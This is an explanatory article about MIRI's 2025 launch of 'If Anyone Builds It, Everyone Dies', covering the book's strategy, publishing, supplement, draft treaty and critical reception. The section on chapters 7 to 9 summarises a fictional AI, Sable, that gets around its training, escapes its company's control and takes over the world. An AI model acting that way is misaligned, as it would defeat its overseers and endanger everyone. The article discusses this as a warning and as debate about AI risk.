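# How MIRI launched "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" in 2025

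## The book and what MIRI wanted it to do

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a short nonfiction book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than any human at almost all mental tasks. Little, Brown and Company published it in the United States on 16 September 2025 with the subtitle *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. The Bodley Head published it in the United Kingdom two days later with a milder subtitle, *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*. Both authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which ran the launch with the publishers. Harlan Stewart and Rob Bensinger called the book MIRI's "major attempt to warn the policy world and the general public" in the organisation's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* newsletter that summer.

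Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and helped found the field of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Soares, MIRI's president, worked at Microsoft and Google before joining in 2014. Yudkowsky's warnings have a mixed record. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, he introduced two founders of the AI company DeepMind to their first major backer, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that nobody did more than Yudkowsky to speed up the arrival of human-level AI.

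The book's thesis is that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. MIRI (2025) quoted the thesis in full in a fundraising appeal. The authors say they mean it literally. They argue that developers do not write out the rules of a modern AI system but train it, adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and so cannot choose the goals it ends up with. A superintelligence with the wrong goals, they argue, would take resources that people need to live, and people would fail to stop it.

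The "if" leaves room for a future in which nobody builds such a system, or people build one much later with far better methods. MIRI holds that never building superintelligence would be a tragedy. The book's thesis also specifies no date. A reviewer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, found the thesis unproven because it depends on three questions the book does not settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would manage to overthrow humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

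Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) use the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to call for an immediate halt to AI development. They argue that the halt has to be international because it makes no difference who builds the AI. MIRI's governance researchers put a draft treaty on the book's website to coincide with the release.

### From research to public warning

Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to do nearly the opposite of what the book asks. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, recalled in its early 2024 mission and strategy update (MIRI, 2024) that the founders wanted smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that the assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly tried to build communities of people who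 would take the risks of such AI seriously. It moved to mathematical theory about how reasoning agents work in 2013, and to a programme with more engineering in 2017. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the 2017 push had "largely failed".

After two years of regrouping, MIRI made policy and communications its main work in 2023. Bourgon gave two kinds of reasons. The first was that MIRI had become less hopeful about technical solutions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models were more impressive than some of the staff had expected, and in a poll that autumn, which most of MIRI's researchers answered, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence was nine years. The second was that outsiders were more willing to listen than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *TIME*, which called for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for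 a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put extinction risk from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Senator Chuck Schumer opened by asking the participants for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. Yudkowsky later described the book as probably the best of the remaining desperate hopes.

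Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, recorded her dissent from the change of direction in the footnotes of the update. She thought research was MIRI's comparative advantage in the longer run, and she expected more from technical arguments aimed at regulators, government science advisers and decision makers in the AI companies than from philosophical arguments aimed at the public. One reader worried that if alignment research made progress, or only seemed to, people might ignore other warnings from an organisation known for saying that alignment is very hard. The reply from MIRI was that its case did not rest entirely on that claim, but that it would keep making the claim because it believed it.

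### How a book was supposed to help

In May 2024, MIRI published a communications strategy that explains how public warning might lead to a halt (MIRI, 2024). MIRI expected legislative compromise to weaken any ordinary AI bill until it was too weak to matter. It thought policymakers would pass strong enough laws only if they had fully accepted that superintelligence would kill them and their children. Targeting policymakers alone would be expensive and probably insufficient, because many rely on advisers to check technical claims and the elected ones want to please their voters. So MIRI also had to reach the advisers, especially those with a background in national security, and the general public.

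In its strategy, MIRI also distinguished material that lasts for years ("rock") from material that follows the news ("wave"). For example, someone might hear about the danger on a talk show, look for more and find a website or book, and then perhaps follow MIRI on social media and keep seeing reminders there. MIRI thought it should start with the lasting material. The projects it was exploring included a short book for general audiences and an online reference for the detail such a book would have to leave out.

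A year later, in MIRI's *Yudkowsky and Soares Announce Major New Book*, Bensinger gave a diagnosis in two parts. Too few people know of the danger, and some of those who do know keep quiet because they worry about looking silly. His remedy was for public figures to start talking about it, which would end the feeling that the subject belongs in hushed tones. In other words, MIRI wanted to move the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice in public without seeming extreme. (The 2024 strategy had put it more strongly: MIRI wanted to "shatter" the window.)

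A book helps with these problems in different ways. Someone who has never heard the argument can learn it by reading. A senator who already believes it but says nothing might speak up if he saw respectable people make it publicly and knew that his colleagues and voters had seen them too. That would explain why MIRI cared so much about bestseller lists, famous endorsers and television, none of which makes the argument stronger. One person who had helped with the drafts wrote that the authors wanted readers to feel that their neighbours and political leaders could also understand the text.

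Comments under the book's announcement on LessWrong, a web forum where many of MIRI's long-standing readers gather, give some informal support for the diagnosis. A volunteer who had spent six months contacting politicians about AI safety reported that some had never heard of the issue, while others knew of it but could make no progress with their colleagues until the public visibly cared. Another commenter had found that ordinary people often hear the whole case, call it interesting and change the subject. Someone replied that this is sensible, since people meet alarming claims all the time and usually wait for others around them to take one seriously before acting on it. If so, informing people one at a time would have little effect.

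The diagnosis also leaves out the many people who know the argument, discuss it openly, and think it is wrong or overstated, as well as those who see the danger but have another reason to carry on. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, quoted an interview with Vice President J.D. Vance, who had recently read *AI 2027*, a scenario of near-term AI disaster. Asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Soares took this as a good sign because Vance was engaging with the real issue. But neither ignorance nor embarrassment was holding Vance back, and more public conversation would not obviously remove his worry about China. Bensinger acknowledged other obstacles but claimed that getting people to take the problem seriously comes first.

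### Why 2025

The decision to write a book came largely from Soares's private conversations. By his account, he noticed in meetings with elected officials in Washington that the message was working, and he told Yudkowsky that the time was right for a book. Soares recalls in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, that these meetings began in mid-2023. His favourite example is a dinner where the other guests, though worried about AI, would mention nothing worse than terrorists or Iranian nuclear material. The elected official there replied that he had a much bigger fear, that AI would improve itself until it wiped out humanity, and that he thought this could start within three years.

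It is unclear how strong this evidence is. Soares says he is not free to share all the details of such dinners, and officials who accept an invitation are probably more interested in the subject than most. Some of Soares's acquaintances suggested that the officials were just telling supporters what they wanted to hear. In June 2025 he wrote that several members of Congress had praised the book privately but that none would yet do so in public. MIRI's theory that people are afraid to speak could explain this, but politeness could explain it about equally well.

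The public evidence is weaker. The supplement lists politicians' statements under the heading *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* Some are plainly about superintelligence and doomsday scenarios, but in another the speaker only remarks that "there are people that say it takes over". The list shows that politicians had begun to mention the subject, but it doesn't show that they were ready to act on it.

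Yudkowsky and Soares also thought they might not have long. The heads of AI companies were saying that AI systems that were better researchers than humans could arrive within one to four years. Soares wrote that he and Yudkowsky hoped this was wrong but did not know that it was. The possible shortage of time made the choice of publisher awkward.

### A commercial publisher and a four-month wait

The authors took the book to large commercial publishers through a literary agency, Brockman, Inc., although MIRI could have put the text online as soon as it was finished. The Bookseller's *The Bodley Head signs urgent AI call to action* reported that Will Hammond, the Bodley Head's deputy publishing director, had acquired the UK and Commonwealth rights from Max Brockman. Yudkowsky had described a similar approach long before in a blog post, *Penguicon & Blook*. He planned to write up all the detailed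 material first, then summarise the easiest parts in a short popular book, and look for an agent and a publisher who believed it could be a *New York Times* bestseller and would spend accordingly on marketing.

In May 2025, Soares announced in the LessWrong post *Eliezer and I wrote a book* that the book would reach shops in September. A newcomer whose friend was terrified of AI asked why anyone who believed the threat was imminent would hold a book back for four months, and offered to read a digital copy that day.

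A MIRI employee replied that nobody was holding the book back. September was about as fast as the publishing industry goes, and a more typical schedule would have added 3 to 20 months. MIRI expected a much smaller audience if it published the book itself. The authors would have released it sooner if they could still have had a top publisher and a conventional media tour. The employee called the wait "a real cost", but thought it hard to avoid for a book that had to reach people who would never hear of it from a friend on LessWrong. In the meantime, the employee recommended *The Problem*, a free introduction that MIRI had recently put online.

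A LessWrong post titled *can someone please explain to me why* also asked why the book was not free. Its author thought that charging for a book meant to stop the apocalypse made no sense and cast doubt on the authors' motives. Another user replied that using a standard publisher was largely the point. Yudkowsky and Soares had already given away a huge amount of writing, which had persuaded the kind of person who reads long blog posts. A conventionally published book could reach other people and change which views they regard as respectable. As for motives, MIRI has said that the book's core function was to raise an alarm and that it cost far more to produce and promote than it earned.

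The case for using a publisher seems reasonable, but it rests on judgement, since nobody can say how many people would have read a free edition in May and MIRI offered no estimate. The respectability argument is probably the stronger one, because a free PDF would have looked like everything else MIRI had put out over twenty years, and newspapers rarely review free PDFs. The drawback was easier to measure. The book came out four months after it was announced, and its authors thought the world might have only a few years.

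### Timeline

On publication day, MIRI looked back on 18 months of work, most of it behind the scenes, in *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025). That puts the start at about March 2024, which is consistent with other recollections. Soares said in May 2025 that the work had taken over a year, and one early reader said at the time that they had seen a draft a year before.

| Date | Event |
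|---|---|
| 2023 | MIRI makes policy and communications its main work; Soares begins meeting elected officials |
| About March 2024 | Preparation of the book begins |
| 29 May 2024 | MIRI publishes its communications strategy, which mentions a short book for general audiences |
| Mid-May 2025 | MIRI and Soares announce the book, and preorders open |
| 16 September 2025 | Little, Brown publishes the US edition |
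| 18 September 2025 | The Bodley Head publishes the UK edition |
| 5 October 2025 | Date of the *New York Times* bestseller lists on which the book first appears |

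## Writing for readers who know nothing about AI

A commercial publisher could bring the book to people who had never heard of MIRI, but they also had to be able to follow it. Most of Yudkowsky's earlier thinking about AI is in the Sequences, a collection of blog posts that *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* puts at 1.2 to 1.4 million words. The new book has about 60,000. Robin Hanson, an economist who has argued with Yudkowsky about AI for many years, read it in a day and published a reply, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025).

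### Parables, short formulas and a story

Yudkowsky and Soares often open a chapter with a parable. In chapter 5 they imagine aliens who feel strongly that a nest should hold a prime number of stones. People do not care about this and would not keep their houses that way by accident. The authors argue that a superintelligence pursuing its own strange goals would be just as unlikely to fill the world with flourishing people by accident. They also use real cases, comparing alignment in chapter 10 with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, and elsewhere telling the story of the man who invented both leaded petrol and Freon.

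Many of the chapter titles are short enough to repeat in conversation, such as "We'd Lose" and "An Alchemy, Not a Science". "Grown, Not Crafted", the title of chapter 2, probably spread furthest. It means that developers train an AI instead of writing its rules. A Yale computer scientist repeated the phrase in her endorsement, and the political scientist Yascha Mounk asked Soares about it in an interview.

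Chapters 7 to 9 tell one story of how humanity might lose. A company called Galvanic sets its new AI, Sable, to think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable works out that it wants new skills, finds a way around its training, escapes the company's control and takes over the world within months. *Resources for Part II*, a page of MIRI's online supplement to the book, explains that stories can be compelling in ways that dry reasoning cannot. It also warns readers not to fixate on this story, which is not a prediction, and adds that a longer book would have explored several. In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), MIRI researcher Max Harms wrote that the authors kept Sable from improving itself very much until it had already won, to show that their argument does not need runaway self-improvement.

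These devices irritated some reviewers. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025) called the book partly "third-rate sci-fi", and Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* criticized the authors for offering a chain of thought experiments instead of the extraordinary evidence their extraordinary claim needed.

The authors also kept quiet about some of their views. According to a review in the magazine Arc, they think people might one day re-engineer themselves, and that their more intelligent descendants might then build a safe superintelligence. The reviewer thought they played this down to build a broad coalition against AI development now. That seems plausible, since a reader can support a halt without sharing those hopes, and many potential supporters would find them strange.

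### One idea in two versions

In Chapter 4, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that training an AI to behave in a certain way does not make it want what its trainers wanted, and that nobody can say in advance what it will want instead. They explain this with aliens who study human evolution and try to guess what humans will like to eat. The aliens know that evolution favoured a taste for fat and sugar, and they might even work out the salt, so they expect humans to like something fatty, sweet and salty, but they would not predict ice cream. *And it was surprisingly good*, an essay about this passage, points out that bear fat with honey and salt flakes fits the aliens' description at least as well. In the same way, someone who knew exactly how engineers had trained an AI would still not know what it would do with control of the future.

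Yudkowsky had put the idea very differently in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster that he wrote in 2022 for people who already followed the debate. He argued there that training an AI hard on an exact loss function (the score that training pushes it to improve) does not give the AI that function as a goal it will keep pursuing when its environment changes. His brief example was humans, who do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how many copies of their genes they leave behind) even though evolution selected them for it. A more recent version, which Harms quotes from a conversation with Yudkowsky, is even harder to follow. An AI might get some terms of its "utility function" about right on the training data, while the situations outside that data that score highest on those terms are nothing like what its makers hoped for.

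The ice cream example helps newcomers a great deal because it requires no technical vocabulary and they can check it against their own lives, since hardly anyone eats dessert to have more descendants. The aliens also show more clearly than the technical version does that a well-informed prediction can be partly right but too vague to establish what humans will actually choose.

The main thing a newcomer loses is the means to argue back. The technical version identifies where to expect trouble, which is when an AI that behaved well in training meets options that training did not contain. The ice cream example fits this pattern, because ice cream did not exist when human tastes evolved, but a reader could easily miss the connection. Hanson noticed it, and his paraphrase of the argument is about what a mind will want outside the context that shaped it. But he is a trained economist and had heard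 versions of the argument before.

A newcomer also won't learn from the example alone why anyone doubts it. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue written for readers of LessWrong, a character called Simplicia objects that engineers constantly train AI systems for very specific tasks and get what they trained for. Paul Christiano, another well-known alignment researcher, has suggested selective breeding as a better comparison than evolution, since breeders can watch the animals and choose the friendly ones. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* grants that the worry about alien drives has real force but treats it as less serious for AIs of middling ability, on the grounds that nobody needs to build AIs with long-term goals that people would be happy to see pursued to the extreme.

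Still, the technical version, *AGI Ruin*, is not much better supported than the book. Yudkowsky relies on a comparison with human evolution in both, so an expert who finds it weak in the book will find it weak in *AGI Ruin* too. Unlike the book, though, *AGI Ruin* shows the expert which step of the argument to dispute.

### Who tested the text

The authors spent about a year cutting the text. In a comment on Soares's announcement of the book, one person who had helped said that he and his colleagues had cut relentlessly to make it more accessible. Another commenter guessed that more than 100 people with many different viewpoints had sent comments on drafts, some of which changed the text. MIRI also ran focus groups, whose participants Soares described as closer to "completely uninformed folks" than to informed sceptics. He did not say how many there were or what they had found difficult.

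One reader thought these were the wrong people to ask. Soares's announcement had quoted Bensinger, a MIRI employee, saying how impressed he was by a draft, and the reader pointed out that MIRI's employees already agreed with the authors. The reader thought it would be "insane" not to have commissioned attacks on the draft from people who know a lot about AI and accept that it might cause extinction, but are not convinced by the unqualified claim in the title. If MIRI had done so, the reader thought, the announcement should have reported their reaction.

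Soares replied that the book was for a broad audience, so MIRI had tested it on that audience. He and his colleagues had also spent plenty of time honing their arguments against informed sceptics, but the results would go into the online material. He had quoted Bensinger only to show that regular readers of LessWrong might still get something out of the book. Another commenter defended him more bluntly, saying that the exact probability of doom was a debate for insiders, not for the outsiders the book was written for.

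Soares's answer is reasonable but incomplete. People who know nothing about AI are the best judges of where a beginner gets lost or bored, but they are unlikely to notice a missing premise, and a book can read smoothly because the author has skipped the difficult part. If the guess that 100 people with varied views read a draft is about right, some of them were probably sceptics, but it is unclear whether anyone asked them to look for holes in the argument.

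It is also unclear how well the testing achieved its aim. *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post by a MIRI employee outside the communications team, describes the book as much more accessible than Yudkowsky's other writing, which the employee knew some people found arrogant. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who broadly shares the authors' view, called it the best long explanation for new audiences. But Transformer found it "such a chore to read", and *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says the book lacks the detailed account of how modern AI systems work that the reviewer had hoped for.

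Mowshowitz noted in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book had average ratings of 4.8 on Amazon and 4.3 on Goodreads a week after release. Those ratings are weak evidence of how beginners received it, because MIRI had spent months asking its supporters to buy the book and had also asked them to review it. The semi-outsider who counted the words of the Sequences is perhaps closer to the intended reader. That reviewer had already gone through some popular books on AI without finding a simple, clear statement of Yudkowsky's case, and "mostly" found it in this one.

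### The online supplement

MIRI put what the book left out on a free website, which it credits its communications team with assembling. The site has pages for the introduction, each chapter, and the Sable story. Each chapter's page answers common questions, then gives longer background. MIRI also published discussion questions for reading groups.

The site is much longer than the book. When MIRI was recruiting translators in the summer of 2025, it expected the site to run to between 150,000 and 300,000 words, two and a half to five times the length of the book. MIRI's *Resources for Introduction* tells visitors to read the book, which MIRI says covers "the entire core argument", and to come to the site with a particular question or objection rather than read it from end to end.

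Many pages begin by listing the questions that the book already answers. For example, MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 6* lists how an AI could beat humanity in a fight, then expands on why it would be risky to try to contain a superintelligence or keep up with it, and on what technologies an AI might develop. The division matters most for chapter 11, on how companies hope to align superintelligence. The book covers how ready the companies are and whether AI could solve the problem for them, while MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 11* covers a self-described "grab bag" of other alignment proposals and reasons for optimism. So readers who favour a particular plan for making AI safe may well have to go online to find MIRI's objections to it.

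This arrangement works less well in other languages. Publishers arranged the book's translation, but MIRI had to find its own translators for the online supplement, and it warned that some translations might come late or not at all. It would not simply post machine translations, because they would run to hundreds of pages that it could not check and might not endorse. Foreign publishers also did not want to print codes linking to a website in English. Readers of an edition without the codes get the claims without the answers to objections, and might not know that the answers exist.

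MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* may be the longest item on the site. At about 132,500 characters, it is more than a third as long as the book. It defines artificial superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Countries that joined would promise not to build one and to prevent anyone under their jurisdiction from doing so. They would also set up an international agency, which MIRI modelled on the body that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its fifteen-seat executive council would reserve five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. MIRI's technical governance team explains its choices article by article and cites precedents, many from nuclear arms control.

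*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes that nobody should own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, while MIRI's draft treaty sets the limit at the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. MIRI explains in a note that the book's number was meant to be clearly safe and that twice as many is probably still safe for some time. The team admits that it is not well versed in international law and that its numbers are guesses, which it left in to make the proposal feel concrete.

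The team kept revising the draft agreement after the launch, and by May 2026 it had fifteen articles. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives its limits in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. The agreement would require monitoring of training runs above 10^22 operations and prohibit any above 10^24. The new version also leaves most of the checking to leading states such as the United States and China instead of a central agency. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published it that July in conference proceedings, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist.

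### "Significantly less coherent"

Clara Collier, who also worries about superintelligence, criticized the book's method in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine Asterisk. She found the book more accessible than the authors' earlier writing and "marginally less condescending", but "significantly less coherent". She advised newcomers who wanted to understand Yudkowsky to read his old blog posts instead.

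Collier also criticized the phrase "grown, not crafted". The authors tell readers to expect alien values in AIs because engineers grow them. Collier pointed out that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write an AI by hand. She questioned why the book spends a chapter on how companies grow AIs if hand-written ones would be just as deadly, and added that growing an AI on human writing might well make it more human. Harms answered that Yudkowsky had never expected anyone to succeed in writing the right values by hand either. The book discusses current systems because readers know ChatGPT, and because the way companies build these systems shows how little they understand them. This makes the authors' position consistent, but it also suggests that the phrase is a little misleading, since a beginner could conclude that a hand-written superintelligence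 would have been safe.

Collier's other main complaint was about how fast AI would advance. The book says that humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence. She thought this made sense only if AI jumps suddenly from manageable to overwhelming, because otherwise people could learn from their failures with weaker systems. Yet she wrote that the book gives such a jump two sentences in the introduction. Harms agreed that weaker systems can teach researchers something, but he argued that the first AI able to take over the world would still be a test that nobody could repeat, however slowly it arrived. He compared it to deflecting an asteroid, where engineers may have launched many spacecraft before but get no second attempt if they fail.

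The exchange continued in the comments under Harms's post. Collier withdrew her claim that the argument needs an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build ever smarter AIs. She still thought the argument needs some kind of sharp break, because Yudkowsky and Soares set out to show that present methods will fail, not just that they might. She did not dispute the weaker claim that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high. Harms agreed that the book does not provide an argument that extinction is certain, but he hoped it would persuade people that superintelligence is extremely dangerous and worth acting on.

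That is a substantial concession from a MIRI employee, given how flatly the book states its thesis. It also bears on how much the supplement can make up for the book's weaknesses. Harms linked to the site repeatedly, and Collier replied that people should distinguish the best version of MIRI's arguments from "the text we actually have in front of us". Her reply seems fair, since MIRI had promised that the book would stand on its own. But Collier said at the start of her review that the book was not for people like her and that she could not guess whether its intended readers would find it convincing, so her review is good evidence about the argument but almost none about whether the simplification worked.

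### Whether anyone used the supplement

Some AI safety researchers had expected this kind of reaction. In June 2025 Buck Shlegeris wrote on LessWrong that he would be surprised if the book persuaded almost any sceptic who had already expressed opinions on the subject. A second researcher predicted that sceptics with detailed views would feel that the book had not even responded to those views. He thought this was acceptable in a book for beginners, but that changing what influential people do often requires good answers to their best objections. A MIRI employee replied that other resources, due out with the book, should help with those readers, and added that some sceptics had found the book compelling, though not wholly convincing, and did not want to say so publicly.

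Shlegeris's own review partly bore him out. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he liked much of the book but thought it failed to justify its strongest claim. He had read only some of the supplement and found it "somewhat lower quality" than the book. He was not sure whether it was worse or just more detailed, because he thinks MIRI's staff are better at simple conceptual arguments than at ones that require attention to detail. If that is right, the supplement is least convincing to the readers it was meant to persuade.

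Other critics seem to have judged the book without its online supplement, which Collier's review does not mention. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics say their work will destroy the world, wanted a single text to answer and chose the book as the nearest thing to a canonical case for AI doom. MIRI had planned to put its strongest replies to sceptics online, but sceptics were likely to argue with the book instead because it came from a major publisher.

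Some people outside the field did read the site. One reader, in a four-star review on a personal website, found the companion page for chapter 13 more direct than the chapter itself and wished the authors had worked with an elite magazine writer. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from people interested enough to write about the book, so ordinary buyers probably used the site less. The site's most visible users are MIRI's own staff, who pointed critics to particular chapters in online disputes.

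At least one critic did look there for an answer. After finishing the book, this commenter wanted to know how MIRI would reply to Christiano's comparison with selective breeding, which seemed to undermine all of chapter 4. The commenter found nothing about it on that chapter's page and asked whether MIRI had no response or just had not written one yet.

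## The title and the decision to state the claim bluntly

Everyone who heard of the book heard its title, including the many people who would never open it or visit its website. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states the book's conclusion in six words and leaves out the full thesis's conditions about current techniques and current understanding. The chapter "I Don't Want to Be Alarmist" is about the opposite habit of avoiding blunt statements. According to *Resources for Chapter 12* in the online supplement, it covers how scientists, engineers and policymakers talk about the danger.

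In June 2025, Soares gave his reasons for bluntness in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He had announced the title the month before, so the essay defends the policy of bluntness behind it and doesn't explain how the title was chosen.

### The argument for courage

Soares thought that many people who understood the danger, especially those working on policy in Washington, were too timid about it. His argument has roughly three premises:

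- Listeners take their cue from the speaker's manner. If someone talks about extinction as though it were shameful to believe in it, listeners will tend to treat the belief as shameful. If the speaker treats it as a serious and fairly obvious threat, they are more likely to take it seriously.
- The speaker has nothing to be ashamed of, because Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers in the field say that there is a real problem.
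- Listeners notice when a request is too small for the danger behind it. Someone who expects everyone to die and asks only for an annual report seems "fishy".

He concludes that people who fear extinction from AI will persuade more listeners by saying so than by raising a milder worry.

In the online supplement, Soares and Yudkowsky add two reasons for stating the claim bluntly that would hold even if people received milder warnings just as well. Measures against deepfakes or AI-assisted bioterrorism would do little to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and there may not be time to introduce people to the subject gradually over many years. They also admit they have no expertise in politics.

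Soares uses "courage" to mean saying plainly what one thinks the main danger is, which a speaker can do politely. For example, speakers can tell a senator what they believe the evidence shows, say that the senator need not agree, offer to explain, and cooperate in the meantime where their interests overlap.

In the comments under the LessWrong copy of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares approved of the statement "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death". He even approved of an AI developer saying that the world should ideally shut down every AI company, but that he is building superintelligence anyway because he expects to do it better than the next person. Soares wrote that the developer's behaviour might be cowardly, but that the statement is courageous if the developer means it.

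The speakers in Soares's bad examples all understate their worries. One is worried about superintelligence but says we can all agree it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons. Another thinks the danger is substantial but says that even a very small chance deserves attention because the consequences would be so large. The same sentences would presumably pass Soares's test if the speakers had no bigger worry.

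Another difference, one commenter noticed, is that nearly all the good examples begin with "I", which leaves the listener free to disagree, while the bad ones tell the listener what "we" all think or what companies should do. If that is why the good ones work, it doesn't help the book much, since its title doesn't include "I think".

People regularly told Soares that he was a truth-loving idealist who would not admit that honesty is sometimes less effective. He answers that honesty does not reduce effectiveness in this case. His evidence for this claim about how audiences react was mostly anecdotal, drawn from dinners with officials and the book's endorsements, including a high response rate among the national security professionals MIRI approached. A reader who chose the essay for wider attention on LessWrong still found the argument only "moderately convincing" and wanted proper research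 on which kinds of rhetoric work on which audiences.

The most useful independent evidence in the comments came from someone who had spent about a year at PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. The commenter had expected people who joined over other grievances to become concerned about extinction later. But when PauseAI got the organisers of "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group with 80,000 members, to share its material, it saw no uptake, and its media campaigns about copyright attracted little attention. The commenter now thinks PauseAI should put extinction at the front of everything it does. This supports Soares's view that it is often no easier to persuade people of the milder worries, although the commenter was not sure why the campaigns had failed, and artists may have had more direct places to take their complaint.

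### The dispute over SB 1047

Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, which he described as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. While friends of his were drafting it, he advised them to be much more explicit about extinction and the need for rules strong enough to prevent it. He wrote that the early drafts had "the faintest of teeth", which legislators soon removed. The legislature then passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

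One of the drafters thought this proved Soares's advice wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a slightly weaker one might have become law. Soares thought the bill had been too weak for anyone to see its purpose. He cited Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said that it would "entrench the tech incumbents" and keep new companies out. Soares took these remarks as signs that politicians saw AI as an ordinary young industry and suspected its leaders of using regulation against competitors. He thought the suspicion was natural, given how little the bill required.

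Soares concedes that the episode does not settle their disagreement, because each man could fit it to what he already believed. As evidence, he quotes Cruz and Vance, but they were talking about AI regulation in general, and neither had a vote on a California bill. Their remarks may show that the message about extinction had not reached two prominent Republicans, but they do little to explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

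Buck Shlegeris pressed Soares on this in the comments. He thought a more restrictive bill would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass, and he asked who would have switched from opposition to support. He thought it would surely not have been the AI companies and venture capitalists who had lobbied against the actual bill and probably persuaded Newsom.

Soares replied that he had wanted a different bill, not the same one with a few more restrictions. He wanted a bill that stated that it was addressing a looming danger described by scientists and industry leaders, and then actually addressed it. He recalled telling the drafters that such a bill would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public conversation, and would matter much more if it did pass. He added that this memory could be hindsight.

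This reply shows that they disagreed less than it first seemed. The drafter wanted a law, and Soares was willing to accept lower odds of getting one in exchange for a better public argument. He thought the actual bill had done harm by implying that annual reports could mostly solve the problem and that nobody could mention extinction and be taken seriously. Shlegeris still thought the bill would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover.

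Another commenter doubted that a modest request looks suspicious, since people who want to end most carbon emissions also support subsidies for solar power, and this seems like normal politics. That seems like a good test of the premise, because listeners are used to campaigners who take what they can get, and become suspicious mainly when a campaigner never mentions the larger aim.

SB 1047 is an odd precedent for a book, because a book can sell very well even if it puts off most of the people who see it. A bill needs a majority and a governor's signature, so every sentence that puts someone off hurts its chances of becoming law.

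### Objections to the blunt claim

Shlegeris also objected to the advice about manner. If a speaker acts as though a contested claim were obvious, he argued, listeners will wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots or is an ideologue, and they will feel less free to ask for reasons. He would state his concerns plainly but signal which of them he expects the listener to find surprising. (He had learned this partly from a blog post that criticized him for treating strange beliefs as obvious in a talk.)

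Soares answered that nobody should condescend or pretend to find something obvious. He was objecting to people who worry so much about whether the chance of disaster is 25% or 90% that they convey only uncertainty when an official asks. He thought they should start with what they are sure of, which is that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing. Shlegeris doubted that this happens often. He also thought Soares's dinner story was evidence about which worries go over well with officials, not about how to voice them. That is a fair reading, and it means the story supports the book's choice of subject more than its blunt tone.

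Other commenters agreed with Soares about plain speaking but did not believe the title. One pointed out that a person can say just as plainly that there is a real threat to human existence and that society should do more about it. Soares accepted that people should look for a position they can state with courage. But he warned against retreating to a tiny chance of a huge disaster, since hardly anyone who has studied the subject thinks the chance is tiny. (Other readers objected that some informed sceptics put it at about 1%.)

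A commenter argued that at a 25% risk, he could not honestly announce that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop", because some ways of stopping it might make things worse. He compared this to the Iranian leftists who correctly said that the Shah's regime should end, but then got a different regime from the one they had hoped for.

The argument for courage supports this title only for people who believe it, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. By the same argument, most of the people whose help they wanted should make the weaker claim that they actually believe.

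The book's title doesn't accuse anyone, but the psychologist Geoffrey Miller wanted to go further than Soares. He argued that anyone who really believed in the danger would call the people building AI evil, and that the public would not believe campaigners who held back. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, who had preordered the book, replied that such talk did not make him want to engage with the people using it. Soares let readers discuss whether avoiding the word "evil" is a failure of courage, but tried to steer them away from debating whether employees of AI companies are evil.

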